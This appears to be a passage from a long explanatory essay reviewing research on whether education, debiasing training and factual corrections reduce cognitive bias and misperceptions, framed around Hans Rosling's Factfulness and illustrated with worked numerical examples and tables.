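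Better reasoning can go with more accurate beliefs in one political group and less accurate beliefs in another, so greater polarization does not mean that education makes everyone more wrong. On climate change, *Pro‐Science Beliefs* reports that more reflective liberals were more likely to see the risks, while more reflective conservatives were less likely to agree with the scientific consensus.

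One explanation, from Kahan, is that clever people are better at defending their side. Fischhoff suggested that educated people may have a better idea of what their group expects them to say. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have proposed an explanation that doesn't require a motive to defend one's side. People who know more about a subject, or think about it more, may start with different and firmer beliefs, and then give those beliefs more weight when they judge new evidence.

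An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a study reports that a gun ban cuts crime, and everyone agrees that studies like it are right 80 per cent of the time. If *p* is how likely someone thought this was before reading the study, the laws of probability say that they should now put it at

0.8*p* ÷ (0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)).

| Reader | Before the study | After the study |
|---|---|---|
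| Knows little, doubts the ban | 40% | 73% |
| Knows little, favours the ban | 60% | 86% |
| Knows a lot, doubts the ban | 10% | 31% |
| Knows a lot, favours the ban | 90% | 97% |

All four readers have reasoned correctly from the same study, but the two who know a lot end up 66 points apart and the two who know little only 13, because the more knowledgeable pair started further apart. In a survey of their opinions alone, knowledge would appear to have polarized them.

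This explanation works better for the surveys than for the experiment with the tables. Participants in the experiment had to say what the numbers showed, and the right answer to that doesn't depend on their prior beliefs. Prior beliefs could still matter if people check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one. In the study by Stagnaro and colleagues, people were 6 points more likely to be right when the answer matched their earlier belief, but politics still made a difference of about 8 points after the researchers allowed for that. So differences in prior beliefs don't seem to explain the whole bias.

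On most Gapminder questions, people have little reason to defend a side, and even on questions about refugees, their opinions hardly affected their scores. Reasoning skill is less likely to backfire on such subjects, but people also have less information to reason from.

### Are reflective people better at judging news?

Pennycook and Rand tested Kahan's idea on news instead of tables. In two studies with 3,446 people, published in 2019, they showed participants true and false headlines and gave them versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test. People who scored higher were better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the headlines suited their own politics. Pennycook and Rand concluded that people fall for false news mainly because they don't think about it enough, not because they think in a biased way.

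Other research supports a general benefit from reflection. *The effects of ideology and cognitive reflection on evidence gathering behavior* reports that reflective people tend to make fewer reasoning errors and look at more loan offers before they borrow. But these are correlations, and reflective people may recognise a false story without much thought because they follow the news more closely. The experiment in which people believed fewer false headlines once they had time to think is better evidence because the same people answered both times.

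*Mind over bias* (Borghi, Tappin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two theories directly. In the study, 504 people in the United Kingdom each rated about ten news messages. They favoured messages that agreed with their views on both political and non-political subjects. The links between this bias and cognitive reflection were small. On political subjects, the evidence leaned towards reflective people being less biased rather than more. This counts against the idea that reflection makes bias worse, but the benefit is too small to rely on.

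Spotting false headlines may also be easier than answering questions about the world. Many false headlines are implausible, so people who stop to think can reject them using what they already know. With a question about vaccination, someone who thinks longer may only recall an out-of-date figure and choose the wrong answer with more confidence.

### Does schooling improve reasoning?

Clever people stay at school longer, so a correlation between schooling and reasoning can't show that schooling improves reasoning. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob addressed this in 2018 by combining studies that compared similar people with different amounts of schooling, for example because a country had raised its school-leaving age. Each additional year of schooling raised intelligence test scores by roughly one to five points. That gain would help little against biases such as myside bias if intelligence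 hardly affects them.

J-PAL's *The Impact of Secondary Education on Economic Decision-Making in Malawi* describes a trial with 2,812 girls in the ninth and tenth grades at 33 public schools. Researchers gave some of the girls, chosen at random, a year's school fees and a monthly cash stipend. Those girls were about nine percentage points more likely to pass the exam at the end of tenth grade.

Four years after the programme, the researchers gave the young women a series of choices about money, involving risk and waiting, and measured how consistent the choices were. Someone who picks a mango over a banana at the same price, and then picks the banana the next time, is inconsistent unless her tastes have changed. The women who had received the support were more consistent, even after the researchers allowed for changes in other skills.

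The lottery decided who got the support, so the support must have caused the improvement. Schooling is the most likely reason, but the girls also received cash, and managing it may have taught them something about making choices. The experiment also measured only whether the women's choices were consistent with one another, and a person can choose consistently while believing that most of the world's children have never had a vaccine.

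## Does learning about a bias reduce it?

Schooling and reasoning ability protect people from biases only unevenly, but schools rarely teach about particular biases. Rosling tried to do this by giving readers a rule of thumb for countering each of the ten instincts he described. Psychologists have tested remedies like this since the 1970s, and their early results were discouraging.

### Do warnings work?

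Fischhoff (1976), in *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, studied hindsight bias, the feeling of having known something all along. He asked 120 volunteers general knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur, and how sure they were of their answers. A third of them saw 25 questions with the right answer already marked and had to respond as they would have without it. On 19 of the 25, they gave the right answer a higher probability than people who hadn't seen it. In further experiments, neither urging people to judge more carefully nor explaining the bias and how to avoid it had any appreciable effect.

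Hindsight bias could also mislead readers of *Factfulness*. Someone who reads that 88 per cent of children have had a vaccine may feel they more or less knew it already. Rosling opens the book with a quiz, which helps because readers who write down their answers can't easily forget how wrong they were.

*A Little Learning* (Fischhoff and Slovic, 1978) reports eight experiments in which people judged how well they would do on various tasks. Almost everyone was overconfident, even after being warned that the tasks were hard.

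Fischhoff's *Debiasing* (1982) reviewed four ways of trying to reduce these two biases: warning people that a bias exists, telling them which way it distorts their answers, giving them feedback on their mistakes, and training them at length with feedback and coaching. Only the long training helped much, and even then the improvements were moderate.

Kahneman wrote in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that decades of research had hardly improved his own intuition, which was as prone to overconfidence as ever. He had become better at recognising situations in which mistakes are likely, but he found other people's mistakes easier to spot than his own, another example of the bias blind spot. The Yale psychologist Laurie Santos calls the belief that knowing about a bias is enough the "G.I. Joe fallacy", after a children's cartoon that ended with the slogan "knowing is half the battle". She explains why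 knowing isn't enough in her video lecture *Cognitive Biases*.

### Why isn't knowing enough?

To correct a bias, a person has to notice when they may be making the mistake, know whether it makes their answer too high or too low, and adjust by the right amount. Suppose someone has read that people are too gloomy about poor countries, and believes that 40 per cent of the world's children have had a vaccine. If the subject comes up in conversation, they may not remember what they read. If they do, they might raise their estimate to 60 per cent, when the true figure is 88 per cent. And if they apply the same correction to clean energy, they will make their answer worse, because people already overestimate how much of the world's energy it supplies.

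People notice some of their biases. In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues tested 727 people on 11 classic biases and asked them whether each had influenced their answers. People's reports correlated at 0.3 to 0.45 with the bias's actual influence, but even a correlation of 0.45 leaves about 80 per cent of the variation unexplained. The researchers also asked about the bias straight after each task, which hardly anyone does in ordinary life.

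Knowing how much to adjust may be the hardest part. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein write in *Categorical Confidence* that few procedures have reduced overconfidence, and that the successful ones may only have suggested to people how to change their answers. If a group is 10 points too confident on average, telling everyone to subtract 10 points will fix the average, but it won't help anyone identify which of their beliefs are shaky.

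Regular feedback does seem to reduce overconfidence. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* notes that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and American weather forecasters find out quickly whether they were right, and they show little or no overconfidence in their work. But weather forecasters are overconfident about general knowledge, so the skill doesn't seem to carry over, and people rarely get such feedback on their beliefs about countries like Senegal.

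### Which methods work better than a warning?

One of the simplest ways to reduce a bias is to consider the opposite. Fischhoff suggested in 1976, without testing it, that people who learn a fact should ask whether they would have believed the opposite. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tried something similar with supporters and opponents of the death penalty, who read studies for and against it. Participants still preferred the studies that agreed with them when asked to be as fair as possible, but not when asked whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

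In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people list reasons for and against each possible answer to a question before choosing one, and their confidence then matched their accuracy better. In a second experiment, writing down a reason against the chosen answer also helped, but writing down a reason for it didn't, presumably because people had already thought of some. The method makes people less sure of a wrong answer but can't supply the right one, and someone who has no idea how many children get vaccines has few reasons to list on either side.

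Statistics courses teach more general rules. In 1986 Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett telephoned students at the beginning or end of an introductory statistics course, pretending to conduct a sports survey. They asked, for example, why baseball players who do brilliantly in their first season often do worse in their second. A statistician would point out that an exceptional season is partly luck, which usually doesn't last, but many people look for another cause, such as the pressure of fame.

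Students gave more statistical answers at the end of the course. Psychologists often measure such a gain with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary). If *d* is 0.5, the average person in the higher-scoring group scores above about 69 per cent of the other group. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, put the gain in Fong's telephone survey at 0.42 to 0.48 for the number of statistical answers and 0.26 to 0.40 for their quality. These are modest effects for a whole course, but the students didn't know they were being tested.

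Forecasters can benefit from much shorter training. Welton Chang, Eva Chen and colleagues reported in 2016 on a four-year series of tournaments in which people predicted world events. Some received less than an hour of training, which taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events happen. Suppose someone has to predict whether a president will lose office within six months. If about 5 per cent of leaders do so in a typical half-year, the forecaster would start at 5 per cent and then adjust for this president's troubles. Trained forecasters scored 6 to 11 per cent better than untrained ones. This is some of the best evidence for training, because the participants predicted real events and kept doing so for months.

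Researchers can also change the task instead of the people, a distinction that Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) trace back to Fischhoff's review. For example, most people think that replacing a car that does 34 miles per gallon with one that does 50 saves more fuel over the same distance than going from 16 to 20. When consumption is given in gallons per 100 miles, people can see without any training that the first change saves 0.94 gallons (from 2.94 to 2) and the second saves 1.25 (from 6.25 to 5). Similarly, printing the percentages in a table reduced political bias much more than explaining how to work them out. Rosling's advice to look for a second number is a way of changing the task oneself, but it only helps people who remember to do it and can find the right number.

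### Do training games work?

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested two kinds of training funded by a US intelligence research agency. The first experiment covered three biases: the bias blind spot, the habit of explaining behaviour by character instead of circumstances, and confirmation bias, which is looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks. Some participants watched a 30-minute video that defined the biases, gave examples and suggested ways to avoid them. Others spent about an hour on *Missing*, a computer game that gave them chances to make these mistakes, then showed them how biased their choices were and had them practise. A second experiment used a new game and video on three other biases, including anchoring.

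The table shows how far the average bias score fell from its level before the training.

| Training | Straight afterwards | At the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% after 8 weeks |
| First video | 19% | 20% after 8 weeks |
| Second game | 32% | 24% after 12 weeks |
| Second video | 26% | 19% after 12 weeks |

Participants also took a test on recognising the biases and telling them apart. Straight after the first experiment, people who watched the video scored 69 out of 100 and those who played the game scored 59, but the players' bias had fallen more than twice as much. Practice and feedback seem to reduce bias more than learning definitions does, although the game also took twice as long as the video.

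These figures probably overstate the effect of the training, because the experiments had no untrained group and people may improve just by taking this kind of test more than once. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, describe another study of the games in which some people watched an unrelated video instead. Those people were less biased eight weeks later than on the day they watched it, although they improved less than people who had played the games.

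### Does training change real decisions?

In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019), Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge tested the first game on business students at HEC Paris. The school offered free training in decision-making, and students chose their own session over a 20-day period. In one of their ordinary classes, they solved a business case that nobody had linked to the game. Only some of the students happened to have played the game by then.

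In the case, which is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, each student runs a motor-racing team and decides whether to race on a cold day despite the risk of engine failure. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines had failed, which form no clear pattern on their own. A second graph shows the races without failures. Students have to compare the two to see that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold. Of the 108 untrained students, 72.2 per cent wrongly chose to race, compared with 58.8 per cent of the 182 trained ones.

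The difference is 13 percentage points, or 19 per cent of the untrained group's figure. Sellier and colleagues originally reported that trained students were 29 per cent less likely to choose wrongly, but the abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* on the publisher's website now gives 19 per cent. Korteling and colleagues took this to mean that the training had worked on about 19 per cent of the students, but if it caused the whole difference, it changed the decisions of about 13 in every 100. Most of the trained students still chose wrongly.

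Because students picked their own sessions, better decision-makers may have signed up earlier. The trained students scored slightly higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, 2.44 out of 3 compared with 2.18. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for these scores and for students' grades, and the effect remained. They also compared only students who trained within three days of the case, before or after, since these students should be more alike. The gap in this group was larger, with 48 per cent of the trained and 73 per cent of the untrained choosing to race.

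That larger gap may also be a sign that the effect faded. The published percentages imply that 24 of the 50 students who had trained in the three days before the case (48 per cent) chose to race, as did 83 of the other 132 trained students (63 per cent). The second figure is not far below the untrained group's 72 per cent. Sellier and colleagues found no significant loss of the effect between students who had trained up to 11 days earlier and those who had trained at least 43 days earlier, but that comparison does not separate out the first few days. With groups this small, the apparent fading could be chance.

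It is also unclear what the students had learned. The game teaches people to look for evidence against their first idea, and here that evidence was the temperature. Yet trained students paid no more attention to temperature in their written answers than untrained ones, and they gave about as many arguments against racing. They did give fewer arguments in favour, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07. They may have become more wary of a tempting option without becoming better at finding the crucial fact. Testing them on a second case, in which caution was the mistake, would show whether they had only become more wary.

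Korteling and colleagues suspect that students learned only a "trick", checking for evidence against a hypothesis, and didn't otherwise change how they think. That may be true, but a trick is still useful if people apply it to a new problem weeks later without a reminder. Rosling's rules of thumb are tricks of this kind.

### How long do the effects last?

Few studies have tested whether the effects of bias training last or transfer to new situations. Korteling and colleagues searched for such studies and screened 52, but only 12 measured a bias at least two weeks after the training, and none did so after more than 12 weeks. Only one, the HEC Paris study, tested real behaviour in a new setting. Eleven of the 12 tested games or videos, which mostly targeted the same six biases because those matter to intelligence analysts. The improvements often lasted, and playing a game twice tended to help,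 but Korteling and colleagues concluded that there wasn't enough evidence that training helps people make better decisions in real life.

A larger review followed in 2025, covering 54 randomised trials with almost 11,000 students. The researchers' own account, *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, reports modest effects and is more cautious than the University of Queensland's press release, *Change my mind* (2025), which says training can reverse erroneous thinking. In the trials, games worked better than lectures, and teaching several biases together worked better than teaching one. Feedback worked well against overconfidence. Confirmation bias hardly changed, which casts some doubt on the results from HEC Paris, where the students weren't assigned at random.

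Some trials are designed in a way that can't show a lasting change in how people think. Stoycheff's *Mitigating cognitive biases in higher education contexts through a brief video-based intervention* tested short videos about 21 biases on 1,038 teachers and students. Everyone watched a scene likely to prompt a biased judgement, and half then watched an extra segment that offered a different perspective on it. The extra segment reduced bias moderately among teachers (*d* = 0.51) and hardly at all among students (*d* = 0.11). But it contained new information about the scene, so viewers may have judged that scene better without learning anything they could use elsewhere.

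The most encouraging results on how long the benefits of training last come from Bishop and colleagues, who studied a university course on critical thinking. The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case, such as someone who may take one of three envelopes, finds $5 in the first and keeps it without looking in the others. Students agreed that this was foolish and committed themselves to the rule. The teacher also put each rule into a short saying, such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses". For the rest of the term, students practised on harder cases, with the rules mixed together so that they had to work out which one applied.

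Bishop and colleagues compared 113 students on this course with 284 on other philosophy courses. The students read arguments that each broke one of the rules, and rated how much reason each argument gave to accept its conclusion, from 1 (none) to 7 (very strong). A good answer was 1 or 2. After 16 months, 28 of the trained students and 66 of the others answered new questions. The table shows the averages for these 94 people.

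| Mistake | Trained, before the course | Trained, at the end | Trained, 16 months later | Others, 16 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring a cause from a correlation | 4.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Ignoring that extreme results tend not to last | 4.8 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Counting money already lost | 4.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Ignoring better alternatives | 5.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 5.0 |

The first two gains had partly worn off, and the last two had hardly faded. The training also covered a fifth mistake, expecting luck to even out. Training on it made no difference, probably because students were already good at avoiding it.

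These are large effects, but three-quarters of the trained students didn't answer the final survey, and those who did may have been the keenest. Students also chose their own courses, one of the researchers taught the trained group, and each survey had only one question on each mistake. The later questions were new but had the same format, which may have reminded former students of the class. So the course evidently taught something lasting, but the surveys can't show whether students use it when they read a newspaper.

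### Can training make people too suspicious?

A person who learns to distrust everything will avoid many errors but will also reject sound arguments. Bishop and colleagues checked for this by asking students to rate two sound arguments. Trained students found them slightly less convincing than other students did, but still clearly distinguished sound arguments from unsound ones.

The problem was more serious in an experiment on clickbait, headlines that use curiosity or strong emotion to get clicks. Wasike (2026), in *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, surveyed 858 American social media users and randomly gave them either training in recognising clickbait or unrelated training. Before and after the training, participants sorted ten headlines into clickbait and ordinary ones. People trained to recognise clickbait became less inclined to click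 on, read or share it. They also recognised more of the clickbait headlines, but their overall accuracy didn't improve.

Suppose, for example, that five of ten headlines are clickbait. Before the training, someone flags three of them and one ordinary headline, so they sort seven of the ten correctly. After the training, they flag four of the clickbait headlines and two ordinary ones, which is again seven correct. They have become more suspicious but no better at telling the two kinds apart.

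*Factfulness* could have a similar effect if its readers come to doubt every gloomy claim, including the true ones.

### Would Rosling's rules pass a test?

The studies above taught rules other than Rosling's, but some are similar. His advice to resist finding a scapegoat resembles the game's lesson about blaming people's character. At HEC Paris, trained students scored lower on a test of that bias than untrained ones (*d* = 0.63). His reminder that curves come in different shapes also has some support. Da Silva, Gupta and Monzani (2023), in *Highlights in psychology*, summarise an experiment in which a brief maths lesson reduced people's mistakes about graphs of exponential growth. His advice to put numbers in proportion did less well in YouGov's 2025 survey, where giving people two comparison figures made their estimates worse overall.

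These results support teaching people one rule at a time, with practice. Rosling gave readers ten rules at once and no feedback after the opening quiz, so his book is more like the videos than the games. His rules are instructions, which is one advantage they have over definitions of biases.

To test the rules themselves, researchers would need to separate them from the facts in the book. They could assign people at random to four groups:

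- One reads a short version of the ten rules with no statistics about the world.
- Another reads the same rules and practises them with feedback.
- Another gets only the message that the world is better than people think.
- The last reads something unrelated.

The test would cover new subjects, with people initially too gloomy about some and too hopeful about others. Participants would write down their own estimates and say how sure they were. The invented figures below show why the mixture of subjects matters.

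| | True figure | No training | Learned only to be more hopeful | Learned to judge better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good thing that people underestimate | 80% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Good thing that people overestimate | 30% | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| Average error (percentage points) | | 30 | 30 | 15 |

On the first subject alone, hopefulness and better judgement look the same. On both together, only better judgement reduces the average error.

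The trial would also need about 390 people in each group at the final test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small effect (*d* = 0.2). If people dropped out at the same rate as in Bishop's study, it would have to start with more than 1,600 in each group. The final test should come at least six months later. It should look like an ordinary survey, as Fong's telephone calls about sport did, so that people use the rules only if they remember them unprompted.

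## Does telling people the facts correct them?

Telling people the right answer, as Gapminder's Worldview Upgrader does, is simpler than training their judgement, but it can fail in three ways. Someone who thinks a fifth of the world's children get vaccines may not believe the true figure of 88 per cent, may believe it but forget it within a month, or may remember it but still think, vote and give to charity as before. The third failure matters because Rosling hoped that a more accurate picture of the world would lead people to act better.

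### Did Rosling teach the Swedes?

Swedes had probably seen more of Hans Rosling than people in any other country had. Ola Rosling (2017), in *The Gapminder Effect has been measured!*, reports that 8 per cent of the Swedish public got the vaccination question right in 2013 and 27 per cent in February 2017. In a follow-up survey, Gapminder used an open-ended question to ask people who had picked the correct answer where they had learned it, and 46 per cent named Hans Rosling or Gapminder.

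If 27 per cent were right in the follow-up too, those who named Rosling or Gapminder made up about 12 per cent of all Swedes. Even if they would all have been wrong without Rosling, about 15 per cent of Swedes would still have been right, nearly twice the share in 2013. So something else probably changed too, perhaps only the wording of the question. Hans Rosling also died in the month of the 2017 survey, and coverage of his life may have reminded people of his message for a few weeks.

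Results can also differ widely between surveys. According to Ola Rosling, more than a third of Swedes were right about poverty in February 2017, up from 23 per cent in 2013. But in the 14-country survey that Gapminder commissioned in 2017, only 25 per cent were right.

A survey without a control group can show that scores rose, but not why. If Gapminder had also asked Danes the same questions in both years, it could have compared the Swedes with people who had seen less of Rosling. The 46 per cent are still decent evidence that he taught some people something, since nobody had prompted them with his name.

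### Do people accept the right figure?

Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets the information. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven of them, run in the United States over 11 years. Only some participants read that about 12 of every 100 people in the country were born abroad. Sides writes on the politics website Good Authority that in one experiment, estimates of the foreign-born share fell by six points among people who read the figure, and by 11 points among people who guessed first and then saw the figure as a correction.

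Arin, Mazrekaj and colleagues (2024) had less success in *Identity and inequality misperceptions, demographic determinants and efficacy of corrective measures*. In March 2020 they asked people in Germany and Britain to estimate four percentages for their own country, including the share of immigrants and the share of income that goes to the richest tenth. On average, people overestimated all four. In December 2021 the researchers questioned 3,072 of these people again. They told a randomly chosen third the true share of immigrants and reminded them of their earlier guess. They did the same for another third with the top income share, and told the rest nothing.

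| Estimate | Germany: effect of the correction | Britain: effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Share of immigrants | −3.3 points (margin of error 3.2) | −2.0 points (4.0) |
| Income share of the richest tenth | −8.0 points (5.2) | −3.8 points (6.3) |

Arin and colleagues conclude that the corrections partly worked in Germany and not at all in Britain. The margins of error are too wide to support that conclusion, because the British effects could be zero or as large as the German ones. Even in Germany, where people had overestimated the share of immigrants by about 12 percentage points, most of that error remained after a correction in the same survey.

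Correcting one belief also didn't improve the others. People who learned that their country had fewer immigrants than they thought didn't lower their estimate of the number of Muslims. This is discouraging for Gapminder because it suggests that people have to learn each fact separately.

### How long do corrections last?

Economists measure how far people move towards a figure with a learning rate, which is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it completely:

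new belief = old belief + learning rate × (figure − old belief).

In 2020 Christopher Roth and Johannes Wohlfart showed people a professional forecast of the chance of a recession. Straight afterwards, people's own estimates had moved on average 32% of the way towards the forecast, but two weeks later they were only 13% of the way there. In a 2019 study of expected house prices, the shift fell from 18% to 13% over two months. In a 2016 study of inflation, about half of the original effect was left after two months.

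Suppose that people learned about vaccination at the rates found in the recession study. Someone who believed the figure was 40 per cent and then read that it was 88 would close 32 per cent of the 48-point gap, moving to about 55 per cent. Two weeks later they would be at about 46. On the Gapminder test, they would choose the wrong answer, 50 per cent, before the correction, straight after it and two weeks later.

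People probably learn more from the vaccination figure than from a forecast, because a forecast is one expert's opinion about the future and a sensible person gives it only some weight. But they may forget the figure faster, since few people need to know it.

Fact-checks have a similarly mixed record. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reviews experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain, where fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate and the improvement was still detectable two weeks later. But when researchers corrected false beliefs about Covid-19 in the United States, Britain and Canada, the effect was gone within weeks. People were hearing new claims about the virus every day, which may have crowded out the corrections.

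In most of these experiments, people heard the facts only once. If Rosling did teach the Swedes, he did it by repeating the same few facts for years.

### Can a correction make things worse?

In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that correcting a false political claim could strengthen belief in it among people whose politics the claim suited. The idea that corrections backfire became popular, but later research, including Nyhan's own, indicates that they usually don't.

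A draft of the immigration paper shows how easily a backfire effect can appear. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2016) reported four experiments in which non-Hispanic Americans rated whether the country should admit more or fewer legal immigrants, from 1 (a lot more) to 5 (a lot fewer). The table compares people who saw the true figure with people who only guessed.

| Survey | What people saw | Change towards wanting fewer immigrants | Margin of error |
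|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | A correction after their guess | +0.24 | 0.24 |
| 2008 | The figure alone | −0.29 | 0.27 |
| 2010, Knowledge Networks | The figure alone | +0.23 | 0.22 |
| 2010, YouGov | The figure alone | +0.04 | 0.20 |

Taken alone, the first survey suggests that corrections backfire, and the second that facts make people more welcoming. The researchers at first suspected that being corrected annoys people and merely reading a figure doesn't. But in 2010, people who merely read the figure moved in the same direction as those who were corrected, if they moved at all. We would expect small, contradictory effects like these if the true effect is close to zero.

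### Do attitudes change with beliefs?

In the seven published experiments, people's estimates of the immigrant population fell but their attitudes barely changed. An experiment in the 2008 survey told people the share of immigrants in their own postal district, and that made no difference either. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people might dislike immigration for other reasons and then give a high estimate that fits, which reverses the usual explanation that high estimates cause the dislike. People who are unsure can also give high estimates because they are hedging, without disliking immigration.

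YouGov found much the same in its 2025 experiment. Respondents guessed the sizes of groups such as transgender people and gun owners, and a random half were then shown the true figures before answering questions about gun laws and access to public toilets. The corrections hardly affected their opinions. Among respondents who were not shown the true figures, those who thought that many Americans were transgender were, if anything, slightly less likely to favour restrictions. We would expect the opposite if people wanted restrictions because the group seemed large and threatening.

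Kardosh and colleagues did find an effect in the last of their 12 experiments on minorities. Participants learned about two college programmes, each with 5 per cent Black students. For one programme, they looked at grids of photographs and got the impression that about 15 per cent of the students were Black. For the other, they learned the true figure from a video. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how much more each programme should do to increase diversity. The average rating was 74.5 for the programme whose figure they had been given and 71.1 for the one they had judged from photographs.

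Kardosh and Sklar conclude that accurate figures can increase support for inclusive policies. A difference of 3.4 points on a 100-point scale is weak evidence for that, and a video differs from a set of photographs in more ways than accuracy. The figure also mattered here because learning that a programme has few Black students gives people a reason to recruit more. Learning that immigrants make up 12 per cent of the population, not 28, gives no such reason, because a person can think that 12 is too many.

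If this is right, facts should change attitudes more when they address people's reasons, and some such facts have changed attitudes. In a study by Ingar Haaland and Roth, people read research showing that low-skilled immigration hadn't harmed the job market, and their support for it rose almost as much as their optimism about its effects on jobs. According to PsyPost's *Researchers uncover a simple way to positively affect attitudes towards immigration* (2020), Alexis Grigorieff, Roth and Diego Ubfal corrected Americans' beliefs about the number and characteristics of immigrants. Attitudes became less negative, and still were a month later.

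But relevant facts don't always change attitudes. In *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026) gave Americans correct information about how many Mexican immigrants receive welfare, a common complaint about immigrants, and it had little effect on their attitudes. They suggest that people who lose one reason for a view find another.

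### Does good news make people act or relax?

*Development Happened. Did Aid Help?* (2022) argues that ignorance of progress distorts the debate about foreign aid. When economists say that the evidence for aid is mixed, people who believe that poverty has got worse conclude that nothing has worked. If so, learning about progress should increase support for aid. But people who hear that a problem is shrinking may instead leave it to others.

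Both could be true, as *Good news about good news?* (Chiancone, Chugh and colleagues, 2024) shows with a simple model. A person contributes to a shared project if δ × *B* > *c*, where *B* is what success is worth to them, *c* is what contributing costs and δ is how much their contribution raises the chance of success. If success is worth $1,000 to someone and contributing costs $20, they will contribute only if it raises the chance of success by more than two percentage points. Someone who thinks the project is hopeless puts δ at zero. Good news could raise it enough for them to join in, but more good news could convince them that the project will succeed anyway, and δ would fall back to zero.

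Chiancone and colleagues tested this on 2,001 Americans in 2023. Participants first answered questions about climate change, and most were too gloomy. For example, the cost of building large solar plants had fallen by about 80 per cent in ten years, and 92 per cent of participants underestimated the drop. The researchers then gave randomly chosen participants up to three correct answers, all of them good news. This didn't change their worry about climate change, their willingness to pay higher taxes, or how much of a possible $100 prize they promised to a climate charity, which was about $22 on average.

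Hearing the good news also didn't make participants more confident that the world would halve its emissions by 2050. Since it hadn't made them more hopeful, the experiment couldn't test whether hope makes people act or relax. People can apparently accept that solar power has become cheap without changing their view of the future.

An earlier experiment by Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding supports the worry about complacency. In 2016 they reported that Americans who read an optimistic account of global emissions felt more hopeful but less motivated to act on climate change. However, they asked people how the message had affected them, so participants could easily guess what the researchers were looking for. Chiancone and colleagues avoided this by presenting the facts as answers to a quiz. *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* describes a trial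 with 932 teenagers in which a positive video improved their answers to six of 11 questions about hope but had no clear effect on what they intended to do.

### What makes people give more?

The clearest increases in giving come from telling people how their own income compares with the rest of the world's. Spiteri, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating Global Income Rank Increases Charitable Donations*, told some Americans where their household ranked in the global income distribution. A family of two adults and four children with $109,000 a year after tax, for instance, is richer than 77 per cent of people. All participants then decided how much of a possible $100 prize to give to a charity that distributes mosquito nets. Those told only their rank gave $48.60 on average, compared with $40.40 in the control group.

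The comparison isn't perfect, because the researchers dropped 76 people whose rank hadn't displayed properly, which could only happen in the groups that were shown their rank. But Gautam Nair had found a similar effect in 2018. Good Authority reports that Americans who learned how rich they were by world standards gave 16 per cent of a bonus to an international charity, and those who didn't gave 10 per cent. People who already knew roughly where they stood didn't change their views on foreign aid, so the effect seems to have come from the new information.

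This supports Rosling's view that accurate beliefs can improve what people do, although the belief here was about how rich the world is, not whether it is getting better. Without the information, participants in Spiteri's study thought the middle household in the world had about $86,000 a year, when the true figure was about $14,500. They were probably thinking of the people around them. They gave more once they learned how poor most people are, but they still put the middle household's income at about $50,000, so the correction closed only about half of the gap.

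The effect may not hold everywhere. A 2022 study in Germany by Dietmar Fehr and two colleagues found that telling people where their income ranked in the world didn't increase their support for policies to reduce global inequality. Participants also learned their rank within Germany, which may have mattered more to them, and the study asked about policies instead of donations.

Information about aid has changed people's views most when it included a comparison. *Can Information Change Public Support for Aid?* (2018) reports that showing Australians how little their government gave, or how its generosity had declined, had little effect on their views. Contrasting Australia's cuts with other countries' increases had more effect. Devpolicy Blog's *Have Trump's cuts made Australians kinder?* (2025) reports that Australians who read an article in 2025 about the likely consequences of American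 aid cuts became more favourable to aid. Readers of such an article get bad news, but they also learn that aid had been doing some good. Rosling would have wanted them to notice both messages, though the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.
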